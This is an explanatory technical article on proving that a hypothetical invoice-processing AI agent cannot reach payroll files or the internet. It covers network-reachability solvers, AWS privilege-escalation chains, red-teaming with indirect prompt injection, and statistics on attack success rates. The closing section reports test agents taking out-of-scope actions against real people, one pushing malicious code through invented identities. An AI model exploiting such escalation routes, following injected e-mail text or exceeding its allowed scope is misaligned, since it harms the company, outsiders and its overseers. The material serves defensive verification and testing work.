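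It is reasonable for a query to continue past a machine reached over SSH, because a person who logs in to a machine can usually start new connections from it. Downloading a package gives no such control over the server, so continuing past a package server overstates what the agent can reach if the server works as intended. But if the server fetches missing packages from outside, a query that stops there misses that outside connection.

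The analyst can do better by adding a rule for how a correct package server behaves. Suppose it fetches missing packages from one public registry (a central library of packages) and makes no other connections on a visitor's behalf. Then anyone who can connect to the server can also reach the registry through it, and nothing further:

| Assumption about the package server | What the code machine can reach |
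|---|---|
| It hands out only the files stored on it | The package server |
| It fetches missing packages from one registry | The package server and the registry |
| It makes any connection its firewall allows | The package server and any outside machine, on port 443 |

The middle row breaks the assistant's invariant, which allows no outside contact of this kind. The registry would receive the name of each missing package, and the assistant would receive whatever file came back. If the company accepts this, it should write the exception into the invariant. The bottom row concerns what happens when a service turns hostile, which a later section covers.

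The company could also delete the package server's route to the internet and have an employee copy in new packages from time to time. Then even the query that continues would show that this way out is closed, whatever the server's software did.

Commercial tools leave this choice to the customer. Tiros can continue through a NAT gateway because AWS knows how its own gateways behave, but AWS doesn't know how customers' installed software behaves. AWS states that its Network Access Analyzer can't produce paths containing customers' own machines that modify how packets are forwarded. Google's equivalent has the same limitation because it can't access forwarding settings inside a customized machine, according to Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions*. An engineer checking the invoice assistant would have to run one query up to the package server and another from there, and then notice that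 the two results form a single path.

### What keeps a path closed

Since December 2020, AWS has sold VPC Reachability Analyzer, a tool based on Tiros. VPC stands for virtual private cloud, AWS's name for a customer's private network. The analyzer, described in the first section, lists the hops on an open path or identifies what blocks a closed one. If several paths are open, it shows only the shortest.

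To explain a closed path, the tool looks for a set of settings changes that would together open a path, each of them necessary. In an example from Bayless and colleagues, a machine can't reach the internet gateway. One way to open a path is to change the machine's firewall rule and give it a public address. Another is to add a route to a NAT gateway, which already meets the firewall and public address requirements.

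This is useful for security as well as for repairs, because it gives an upper limit on how many changes separate the assistant from the internet. Opening the code machine's direct path would take three changes: a route, a firewall rule and a public address. Bayless and colleagues ran the analysis on 1,000 real customer queries with the answer "unreachable". It produced a complete explanation for 63% of them, and in 60% of those a single change would have opened the path. Many of these customers were probably trying to repair connections they wanted, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often a single change would open a deliberately blocked path.

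When a tool shows only the shortest path, its result can't prove that all traffic passes through a firewall, because a longer path might avoid it. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) describes a feature that addresses this. The customer excludes the firewall from the query, and any path the tool still finds bypasses the firewall.

### Speed and size

Backes and colleagues timed the two working versions of Tiros on 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018. They also built artificial networks of increasing size and asked for every open path from the internet to any machine.

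| | Datalog (solver: Soufflé) | SMT (solver: MonoSAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per snapshot | 5.1 seconds | 1.39 seconds |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 seconds | 1.79 seconds |
| Slowest | 45.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Artificial networks of 10,000 machines | Solved in most cases | Solved in most cases |
| Artificial networks of 100,000 machines | Never solved | Solved in most cases |

The SMT version was slow on one family of artificial networks. With 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour, while Soufflé took 81 seconds. Those networks had a vast number of open paths, and MonoSAT has to run again for each one. Checking an invariant is easier because a single forbidden path is enough to show that it fails.

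### "Impossible through testing"

Backes and colleagues write that Tiros gives users assurance about their networks that "would be impossible through testing". They argue that many customers' networks are too large for anyone to find the problems by sending test packets or hiring people to break in.

The claim is right for statements about every possible packet. A tester who sent a billion packets a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try all 2 × 10³¹ headers. The solver rules out all of them at once when it finds that edges 1 and 2 can't both be open. It can also check a network before it is built. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates used Tiros to prove invariants of new network designs before deploying them, including that no path would let an attacker take data out.

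But the claim covers only whether the configuration lets packets through, not what a program does with the packets it receives or what data leaves over a connection the company permits. It also rests on argument, since Backes and colleagues didn't measure Tiros against human testers on the same networks.

### SecGuru and Batfish

Other companies have used similar methods for years. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's SecGuru, which translates firewall rules into formulas about bit patterns and checks them with Z3. SecGuru examines individual rule lists and doesn't search for paths across a whole network. Microsoft used it to cut one list from over 3,000 rules to under 1,000 without a major outage. Batfish, which analyses both physical and cloud networks, originally used Datalog, as one half of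 Tiros does. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish's developers dropped Datalog because it was too slow and couldn't easily express complicated router behaviour. Their replacement is 1,500 times faster at computing how the network will forward traffic. The demonstration in Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* checks whether outsiders can reach certain machines only by SSH, and finds one with its database port open because of a leftover rule labelled "Connectivity test".

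### What the model leaves out

Bayless and colleagues call Tiros complete "for the subset of AWS VPC semantics it supports", meaning it will find any existing path that uses only features in its model. It may miss paths that use other features, and AWS documents many of these gaps.

According to AWS's 2026 user guide, *Reachability Analyzer*, the tool supports firewall rules based on the five header fields, but not lists of domain names or rules in the language of Suricata, a program that inspects the contents of traffic. This matters for agents because a company might let the code machine contact the registry directly, through a firewall that permits only the registry's domain name. The tool couldn't confirm that this rule works, because the header contains an address and no name.

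The tool ignores an unsupported rule that takes priority over the rules it can analyze. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer additional detail codes* advises checking the result against the firewall's real behaviour. If the ignored rule blocks traffic, the result may be a false alarm. If it admits traffic that a later rule would block, the tool could miss an open path, which is the more dangerous error.

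The tool also considers only IPv4, the older kind of internet address. A machine with no way out over IPv4 may still have one over IPv6, which the analysis would miss. AWS's list of explanation codes includes unsupported features, such as IPv6, among the common causes of a "no path" result. An engineer should rule out that cause before treating "no path" as proof.

Network Access Analyzer searches for all paths of a forbidden kind, but it doesn't analyse the rules of AWS's network firewalls, so it may report paths that a firewall blocks. It can also miss open paths, because it doesn't follow traffic that leaves through one internet gateway and enters another private network. The internet in between is outside AWS's model. Batfish followed such a path in its demonstration, between machines in two AWS regions.

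Even a perfect model describes the network only at the time of the snapshot. If somebody adds a route to the code machine's subnet an hour later, the old proof doesn't cover the new network. Reachability Analyzer does not complete an analysis if the network changes while it is running. In Google's tool, changes take 20 to 120 seconds to appear in the analysis, and up to 15 minutes for some resources, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Connectivity Tests*. Many companies go much longer than that between checks. Brown and colleagues found that changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks, and Jayaraman and colleagues traced many of Microsoft's deviations to administrators debugging live problems. Microsoft therefore collects configurations at regular intervals and checks each change against the rules for that type of device.

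The proof assumes that every component obeys its specification. This is hard to guarantee for routers, even when nobody is attacking them. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's modelling errors came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its settings refer to an undefined rule. They now compare Batfish's predictions with real router software every day, which has greatly reduced the errors but can't rule them out. AWS has an advantage because it writes both the network software and the model, although Backes and colleagues report no comparison of the two.

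The company has to supply the specification for the package server, so the proof is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of what the server does. A real package server failed to contain AI agents in July 2026, as a later section describes.

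## Can an agent gain access it was not given?

A policy proof covers one request and a network proof covers one packet, and both assume a fixed configuration. But some requests start programs that run under a different role, and others create roles or rewrite policies. An agent allowed to make such requests can gain access that nobody gave its own role.

### The path through the code service

The invoice assistant can get a payroll file in two requests:

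| Request | Who makes it | Why AWS allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program | The assistant's role | The assistant may submit programs to the code-execution service |
| Read a payroll file | The code service's role | That role may read every bucket in the account |

A solver that checks the assistant's role will correctly prove that it can't read payroll. Someone reviewing the code service's role might approve it, since the analysts who use the service need access to many buckets. The invariant fails only because of how the two roles combine. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding such chains, reports that nearly every real AWS attack path its developers have worked on looks like this. No single step stands out, so the path survives a policy review.

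Here the assistant only uses a service that another team set up. It would have more ways to reach payroll if it could start a new code service and choose its role, replace the program that an existing service runs, or change the policy of a role it can use. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) describes a public catalogue that lists more than 60 such routes on AWS and what each requires. For instance, an attacker with permission to replace a service's program gains nothing unless such a service exists, it has a role, and something runs the program. One entry covers the code interpreter that AWS sells to agent builders. Anyone allowed to create an interpreter, give it a role and run code in it can use that role's permissions.

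### Graph search over roles

The simplest way to find these chains is to search a graph. NCC Group's *Principal Mapper* (PMapper) is an open-source tool that draws every user and role in an AWS account as a point. An arrow from A to B means A can act as B, directly or by some equivalent means, such as starting a machine that runs with B's permissions. To check whether A can read a file, PMapper looks at A's own permissions and then those of every user or role A can reach along the arrows. In NCC Group's example, a user without permission to read a stored file can launch a machine that has it.

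For the invoice assistant, the search has to follow only one arrow, from the assistant's role to the code service's role. The code service's role can read payroll, so the arrow and that permission together form the counterexample.

PMapper evaluates the policies locally, on the user's computer. Since 2021 it has also accounted for organisation-wide limits, according to Steringer's *Tool Release* (2021). But it can follow only the kinds of arrow that its developers have programmed. Datadog's catalogue lists the code-interpreter route as one that PMapper misses, and 27 of the catalogue's 65 routes were missed by every open-source tool that Datadog Security Labs evaluated.

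The results also depend on the question asked. According to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, the tool's built-in escalation report lists ordinary users and roles that can reach an administrator, meaning a user or role that can do effectively anything. The code service's role can read every bucket but is not an administrator, so the report would not include it. An engineer would have to ask specifically who can read payroll.

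AWSHound, which SpecterOps released in August 2026, draws an arrow only after combining all the policies that affect a permission. Its developers give the example of a role whose policy lets it create small cloud programs and hand them any other role. A tool that read only that policy would wrongly report an escalation, because the role also has a *permissions boundary*, a second policy that caps what the role may do and grants nothing. The boundary doesn't mention handing over roles, so AWS refuses the request and AWSHound draws no arrow.

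The tool has 156 kinds of arrow, and its path search follows 36 of them, roughly those that take an attacker to a new position. The search doesn't follow permission to decrypt data with a key, which is real access but doesn't give the attacker a new position. Other arrows record facts that aren't access by themselves. For example, a role's policy may name a user as someone who can act as the role, but the user still needs permission to do so.

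When a condition depends on facts that exist only when a request is made, such as the sender's address, AWSHound assumes whatever favours the attacker. This over-approximates access, but the analysis as a whole is not sound, because the tool doesn't model networks and assumes an encryption key is closed if it can't collect the key's policy. It also leaves out storage buckets unless the user asks for them, so a default run would never show a path to payroll.

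### Can an algorithm always find a leak?

Graph search is enough for the code-service path because the two requests don't change any roles or policies. If an attacker can create roles or rewrite policies, the graph's arrows change during the attack, and the search has to cover configurations that don't exist yet.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every access-control system. They describe a system by an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each *subject* (such as a running program) and a column for each *object* (such as a file, though subjects count as objects too). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of operations: entering or deleting a right,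 or creating or destroying a subject or object. One command might be

if *x* has `own` over *f*, then enter `read` into the cell for *y* and *f*

which lets the owner of a file share it with anyone.

A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't already contain it. The starting matrix is *safe* for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, because owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Escalation tools do something similar when they leave out administrators.

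The proof builds an access-control system that simulates a *Turing machine*, an abstract computer with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells. At each move, the machine reads the symbol in one cell, replaces it, changes state and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually enter a given final state.

| Turing machine | Access-control system |
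|---|---|
| Cell number *i* | Subject *s*ᵢ |
| Cell *i* is followed by cell *i* + 1 | *s*ᵢ has the right `own` over *s*ᵢ₊₁ |
| Cell *i* contains the symbol X | *s*ᵢ has a right called X over itself |
| The machine is in state *q* and reading cell *i* | *s*ᵢ has a right called *q* over itself |
| The machine makes a move | A command deletes the old rights and enters the new ones |
| The machine moves to a cell it has never used | The command also creates a subject |

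At most one command applies at any moment, so the system goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible.

"Can the assistant ever read payroll?" is a narrower question because it names the subject and the object as well as the right. Tripunitara and Li (2006) proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this version is undecidable too. They also corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper without overturning its main results.

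The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but some restricted kinds of system do have one:

| Kind of system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

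No known method quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. PSPACE-complete problems, such as comparing policies with wildcards, are at least as hard. The one-operation case is also unrealistic, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

### Take-grant systems

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) explains that researchers developed take-grant systems in response to the 1976 result. In these systems, a program with the *take* right over another can copy any of the other's rights, and a program with the *grant* right over another can give any of its own rights to the other. Programs can also create new programs and objects, and give up rights.

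If every point in the graph is an active program, the test for sharing is simple. Program A can acquire a right that program S has if a chain of take and grant rights connects them. The direction of each link makes no difference, which is surprising. Suppose S can read payroll and has the take right over A, while A has no rights over S. They can still pass the right to A:

1. A creates a program N, with take and grant rights over it.
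2. S takes from A the right to grant things to N.
3. S grants N the right to read payroll.
4. A takes that right from N.

This works only because S cooperates. Snyder calls it theft when A acquires the right without any original holder granting it. To steal the right, A must be able to obtain the take right over one of those holders. Nobody has the take right over S in the example, so A can't steal the right to read payroll.

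The invoice assistant is in a stronger position because the code service runs any program it receives. This in effect gives the assistant the take right over the service's role, so the assistant can gain that role's access without anyone at the company cooperating or even noticing.

### What the theorem means for cloud policies

AWS policies contain denials, conditions and name patterns, which take-grant rules lack, so the fast test doesn't carry over. The undecidability theorem doesn't strictly apply either. Its proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, and any real system has room for only so many. (Predicting what an agent will do with the access it has is a different problem with its own undecidability result, which a later section covers.)

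Harrison and colleagues warn that finite resources make safety decidable but not easy to decide. A finite problem can still be far too large to solve by trying every possibility. If an attacker could leave each of 300 policies unchanged, rewrite it or delete it, there would be 3³⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10¹⁴³. Analysts therefore limit how many roles an attacker may create and how many steps an attack may take, then use a solver to search the remaining possibilities.

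### Model checking

*Model checking* searches all the states a system can get into for one that breaks a requirement. Shevrin and Margalit (2023) applied it to AWS permissions in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*. In their model, the *attacker state* holds the current request and a list of the users and roles whose credentials the attacker has. The *organisation state* holds the company's accounts, roles, policies and other resources, along with a fixed number of empty slots for resources the attacker might create.

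A formula based on AWS's documentation decides whether the policies allow a request. If they do, the *action semantics* specify what changes. When the attacker acts as a role, for example, the model adds that role to the attacker's list. When the attacker rewrites a policy, the model marks the policy as "updated" and assumes it now allows everything, because an attacker would choose the most permissive text. The solver then doesn't have to consider every possible policy.

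The model similarly simplifies names by recording which patterns in the company's policies a role's name matches, rather than storing the name letter by letter. Two names that match the same patterns are interchangeable, so the solver can work with yes-or-no values alone.

The search begins with attacks of one step, then tries two, and so on. For *k* steps, the solver looks for states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ that satisfy

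*Start*(*s*₀) ∧ *Step*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *Step*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ *Target*(*s*ₖ)

*Start* describes the company's current configuration and the credentials the attacker begins with. *Step* is true when one permitted action leads from one state to the next, and *Target* is true when the attacker has done the forbidden thing. A solution is a counterexample that lists the attacker's actions in order. If there is no solution, the solver tries *k* + 1.

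This *bounded search* can find attacks but can't rule out longer ones. A method called *k*-induction can rule out attacks of any length by proving that no attack succeeds within the first *k* steps and that after any *k* safe steps in a row, the next step is also safe. Shevrin and Margalit describe induction but left it out of their program to concentrate on finding attacks, so when the program finds nothing, it has not proved that the configuration is safe.

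### Five steps to a classified bucket

Their main example has a role called `dept2/Admin`, which manages the roles of one department. It may create and change any role whose name begins with `dept2/`, except that a deny statement stops it from changing itself. A bucket called `classified` has its own policy, which lets roles whose names begin with `dept1/` read the files and denies everyone else.

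An attacker with the credentials of `dept2/Admin` can still read the files:

| Step | Permission used |
|---|---|
| 1. Create a new role in department 2 | `dept2/Admin` may create roles with that prefix |
| 2. Give the new role full access to storage | `dept2/Admin` may change any role with that prefix except itself |
| 3. Act as the new role | `dept2/Admin` may use the roles it manages |
| 4. Delete the bucket's policy | The new role may manage buckets |
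| 5. Read a classified file | The new role may read files, and the denial is gone |

Every rule works as written. The deny statement protects `dept2/Admin` from changes but doesn't cover a role that `dept2/Admin` has just created. The bucket's denial covers the new role, but only until the new role removes it. A solver that checked the original policies against the invariant "no role in department 2 reads classified files" would find no violation.

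A search over a fixed set of roles would miss this chain, because the role it depends on doesn't exist when the search begins. AWSHound handles a similar case by checking for a predefined combination of permissions. If someone can create a role, give it administrator permissions and act as it, the tool draws a single arrow from that person to the whole account.

### How well the search works

Shevrin and Margalit tested the program on a laptop, using configurations from a large financial institution. They planted attacks of one to five steps in five accounts, each with 200 to 700 roles, policies and similar resources. The program found every attack in under 40 seconds. A version that handled names as text was much slower and found none of the five-step attacks within 20 minutes.

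Searching across accounts took longer. The program found a planted two-step attack in 26 seconds with five accounts, 63 seconds with ten and 389 seconds with eighty. These measurements don't support the claim in the paper's abstract of results in under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts".

The institution's security team then used the program on policies that were not yet in production. The program found at least one route for 99 of 141 questions about who could reach a bucket or message queue. About 60% of the routes had only one step, and some of those were intended. Only two had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings required a fix, and changing a single policy usually closed most of the routes to a target. In one case, somebody had copied a policy from another account without updating the account numbers, so its deny statement named a role in the old account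 and had no effect in the new one.

The search found no route of up to ten steps for the other 42 questions. According to Shevrin and Margalit, the targets were unreachable, though the ten-step search alone could not have established that.

The model's assumptions can cause errors in both directions:

| Assumption | Possible error |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows which resources exist | Overstates the danger |
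| Firewalls and routes never stop the attacker | False alarm |
| Conditions that the model can't evaluate turn out in the attacker's favour | False alarm |
| The attacker uses only escalation techniques that researchers have published | Missed attack |
| The attacker creates only a limited number of new resources | Missed attack |

The limit to published techniques matters most for agents because they use new services. The model covers machines, small cloud programs and several other services that run under a role, but not AWS's code interpreter for agents. An engineer who ran the model on the invoice assistant's account would have to add the code interpreter by hand, or the model would miss the path to payroll.

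### Attack planning

In AI research, a *planner* is a program that receives a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024), in *CloudLens*, used one to find attacks. They describe a configuration as a collection of short facts, such as

⟨assistant, can use, code role⟩

⟨code role, can read, payroll⟩

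One kind of action passes permissions along. Applied to these two facts, it adds ⟨assistant, can read, payroll⟩. Another kind handles permission to change permissions. If A may give B access to C and the attacker controls A, the planner can add the fact that B has access to C. Every action adds one point to a plan's score, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. Without this penalty, it would pad its plans with harmless actions, such as reading a public file.

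PMapper's escalation report only checks whether a user can reach an administrator, while the planner looks for six kinds of attack, including copying sensitive data to a public bucket, deleting data and encrypting it for ransom. Across 14 real AWS configurations from commercial organisations, the planner found 507 non-administrator users whose credentials, if stolen, could be used to carry out at least one of the six attacks. In nearly every configuration, at least one user could hold data to ransom.

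Most plans had two or three actions. The first action only marks a user as compromised, so in a two-action plan the second can be a direct use of permissions the user already has. The longest plan that Kazdagli and colleagues describe has six actions. In that plan, a user acts as one role and uses it to act as a second role, which can attach an administrator's policy.

PMapper found far fewer vulnerable users in the same data. Much of that difference must arise because PMapper did not check for ransom or data theft. A fairer test of the planner is a public set of 31 escalation scenarios, of which it found 19. The other 12 involve services that Kazdagli and colleagues left out to keep the problem small enough for the planner.

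Some findings were real but harmless. At one company, many users could copy "sensitive" data to a public bucket, but the data was synthetic and meant for software developers.

The planner often ran out of memory on large configurations, the largest of which had over 12 million permissions. Kazdagli and colleagues therefore divided the data by account and, where necessary, into groups of users, which risks missing attacks that cross from one account to another. They also proved that finding the shortest attack is NP-hard.

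The planner's list of actions does not include creating a role or deleting a bucket's policy, so it could not have found the five-step route to the classified bucket. Shevrin and Margalit's program can find that route, but it looks only for the action the user names as the target, whereas the planner comes with definitions of six attacks. PMapper is the simplest of the three and can answer questions about a payroll bucket, as long as its graph includes the right arrows.

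### Closing the path to payroll

The company could close the code-service path by giving the service a new role that can read only the invoice bucket. Rerunning the graph search would then show that neither the assistant's role nor the service's can read payroll.

To show that no longer chain exists, an engineer could use induction on a slightly stronger statement: "the attacker has only these two roles, and every policy is unchanged". It is true at the start. Suppose that neither role may change a policy, create or act as another role, or start or alter a program that runs under another role. Then no permitted action can make the statement false, so it stays true however many steps the attacker takes. Since neither role can read payroll under the present policies, the attacker never can. (The engineer also has to check the payroll bucket's own policy, because within one account a bucket's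 policy can grant access by itself.)

The way the company writes the two policies determines how much this proof relies on knowing every escalation technique. If a policy allows nearly everything and denies only the known dangerous actions, a newly discovered technique could invalidate the proof. Datadog Security Labs observes that each service AWS adds brings new variations. If the policies allow only reading invoices and submitting programs to one service, the engineer needs to understand just those two actions.

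## What does red-teaming an agent measure?

Suppose the company has not yet narrowed the code service's role. The analysis has shown that the invoice assistant can reach payroll through the service, but not whether a supplier's e-mail could get the assistant to use that path. A solver can't settle this because no formula describes what the model will do with a given e-mail, so a red team tests it by sending e-mails to the assistant.

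### Setting up the test

The testers first choose a goal, here getting a payroll file out of the company, and then choose where the hostile text enters. In a *direct* attack, the attacker is the agent's user and types the text to it. In an *indirect* attack, the attacker plants the text in something the agent reads while working for someone else. A supplier who writes to the invoice assistant can only attack indirectly.

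The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can learn from failed attempts. A *fixed* test replays a list of attacks written earlier, often against other models. An *adaptive* attacker, which can be a person or a program, changes each attempt based on what the agent did in the last one. Automated attackers typically use one language model to write candidate texts, score the agent's responses, and vary the texts that came closest to succeeding.

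The testers also need a way to recognise success. They could put a dummy payroll file containing a unique number in the bucket, and have a program look for that number in everything the assistant sends out. Some goals, such as getting the agent to mislead its user, need judgement, and testers often use another language model to judge them. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

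### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and criteria for success. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts.

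They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model repeatedly, on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks worked much better than direct ones:

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
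| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. More capable models were not consistently safer. The figure for ten attacks is probably more relevant to the invoice assistant, since a supplier can send ten e-mails.

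### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers have often tested defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that comes with a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how little a good score on such a test can mean. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero, and attacked each one adaptively. Three of the defences they tested on AgentDojo were:

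| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text the model should trust | about 1% | over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% | over 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The most resistant of the four they tested still let 71% of adaptive attacks through.

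Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of scenarios, the humans broke every one and the automated search broke 69%. The human figure is for the whole group, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program, but it does suggest that a company that tests only with software will miss attacks that people can find. Because language models that score attacks can also be fooled, Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. They conclude that testing in general can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

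A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, so Gray Swan now also runs a recurring competition, intended to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary code checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

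The attackers could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real supplier would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The bound seems right for equally skilled attackers with less information, but the results of Nasr and colleagues don't support extending it to more determined attackers.

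Rates from different tests are also hard to compare because testers use different denominators. The Arena's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging after seeing the agent's response. In the 2025 competition, the 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but the organisers published an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions.

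According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the Arena five times between early 2026 and August. It has also started a public bounty for indirect attacks on the agent software that companies run.

### Results for newer models

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Attack success rates have fallen, but they vary a great deal with the number of attempts and the setting.

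Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 when the model was writing code, and on 2.09% with extra safeguards turned on. When the model was using a web browser without those safeguards, attacks succeeded about 31% of the time.

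The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate with 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, although Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness to indirect injection, or about one failure in 35.

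### What zero successes can prove

A result of zero in 129 looks like proof of safety, but a model with a small failure rate could easily produce it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%. Any higher rate would have produced an unbroken run of failures less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives

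*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Successes in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 129 | 2.3% | about 230 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

By the same rule, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 1,000 runs. Few companies will test an invoice assistant that many times, but the assistant might process 10,000 e-mails in a year. The chance of at least one such event in 10,000 runs is 99.995%, and the expected number is ten.

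Which e-mails count as runs depends on what triggers the dangerous behaviour. If the assistant leaks payroll data only when it reads a hostile e-mail, only hostile e-mails count towards the 10,000. If it sometimes searches payroll without provocation, every e-mail counts.

The last row of the table matches a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant by prompt injection failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as a sign that developers have made such attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below one in 2,000, but that bound may not hold for an attacker unlike the previous ones.

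### When attempts are not independent

The figures for Opus 4.5 show that attempts on one model can be far from independent. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. In some scenarios an attack probably succeeds within a few attempts, while in others almost every attack fails. If so, a hundred failed attacks in one scenario are weak evidence about the next, and a thousand variations on one supplier e-mail provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

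Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem, because the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the average success rate over the kind of e-mail the testers sent, whereas an attacker looks for the e-mail most likely to work. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible wordings always works and the others never do. Testers who try 3,000 of them at random will miss it 70% of the time. They will then correctly report an average success rate below 0.1% (the true average is 0.01%), but an attacker who finds the wording that works will succeed every time.

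An attacker who learns from each failure should also have a better chance on the next attempt, so *p* should rise during the attack. The evidence is mixed. In the Arena, successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the competition. But participants differed greatly in skill and could switch models and scenarios at any time, so the overall rate could stay steady even if individuals were improving.

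Updating the model also invalidates the calculation, because the *n* failures apply only to the version that the testers attacked. After an update, the count restarts at zero. AISI's work in the summer and autumn of 2026, which began with an accident, shows how much a rate can change between versions.

### AISI's test in July 2026

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. AISI discovered this during a routine test of hacking ability, in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

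AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and AISI's security team noticed only because general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

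No agent broke out of its sandbox. The internet was in every agent's reach set before the first run, as anyone could have learned from the configuration. AISI learned from the runs how agents would use that access, including that they would open accounts, write to strangers and leave messages for one another. Willison was surprised that AISI had let the agents onto the open internet at all but, given that access, not surprised that they attacked real targets. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A reachability analysis would have reported a violation only if somebody had first written down an invariant such as "these agents contact nobody outside the test".

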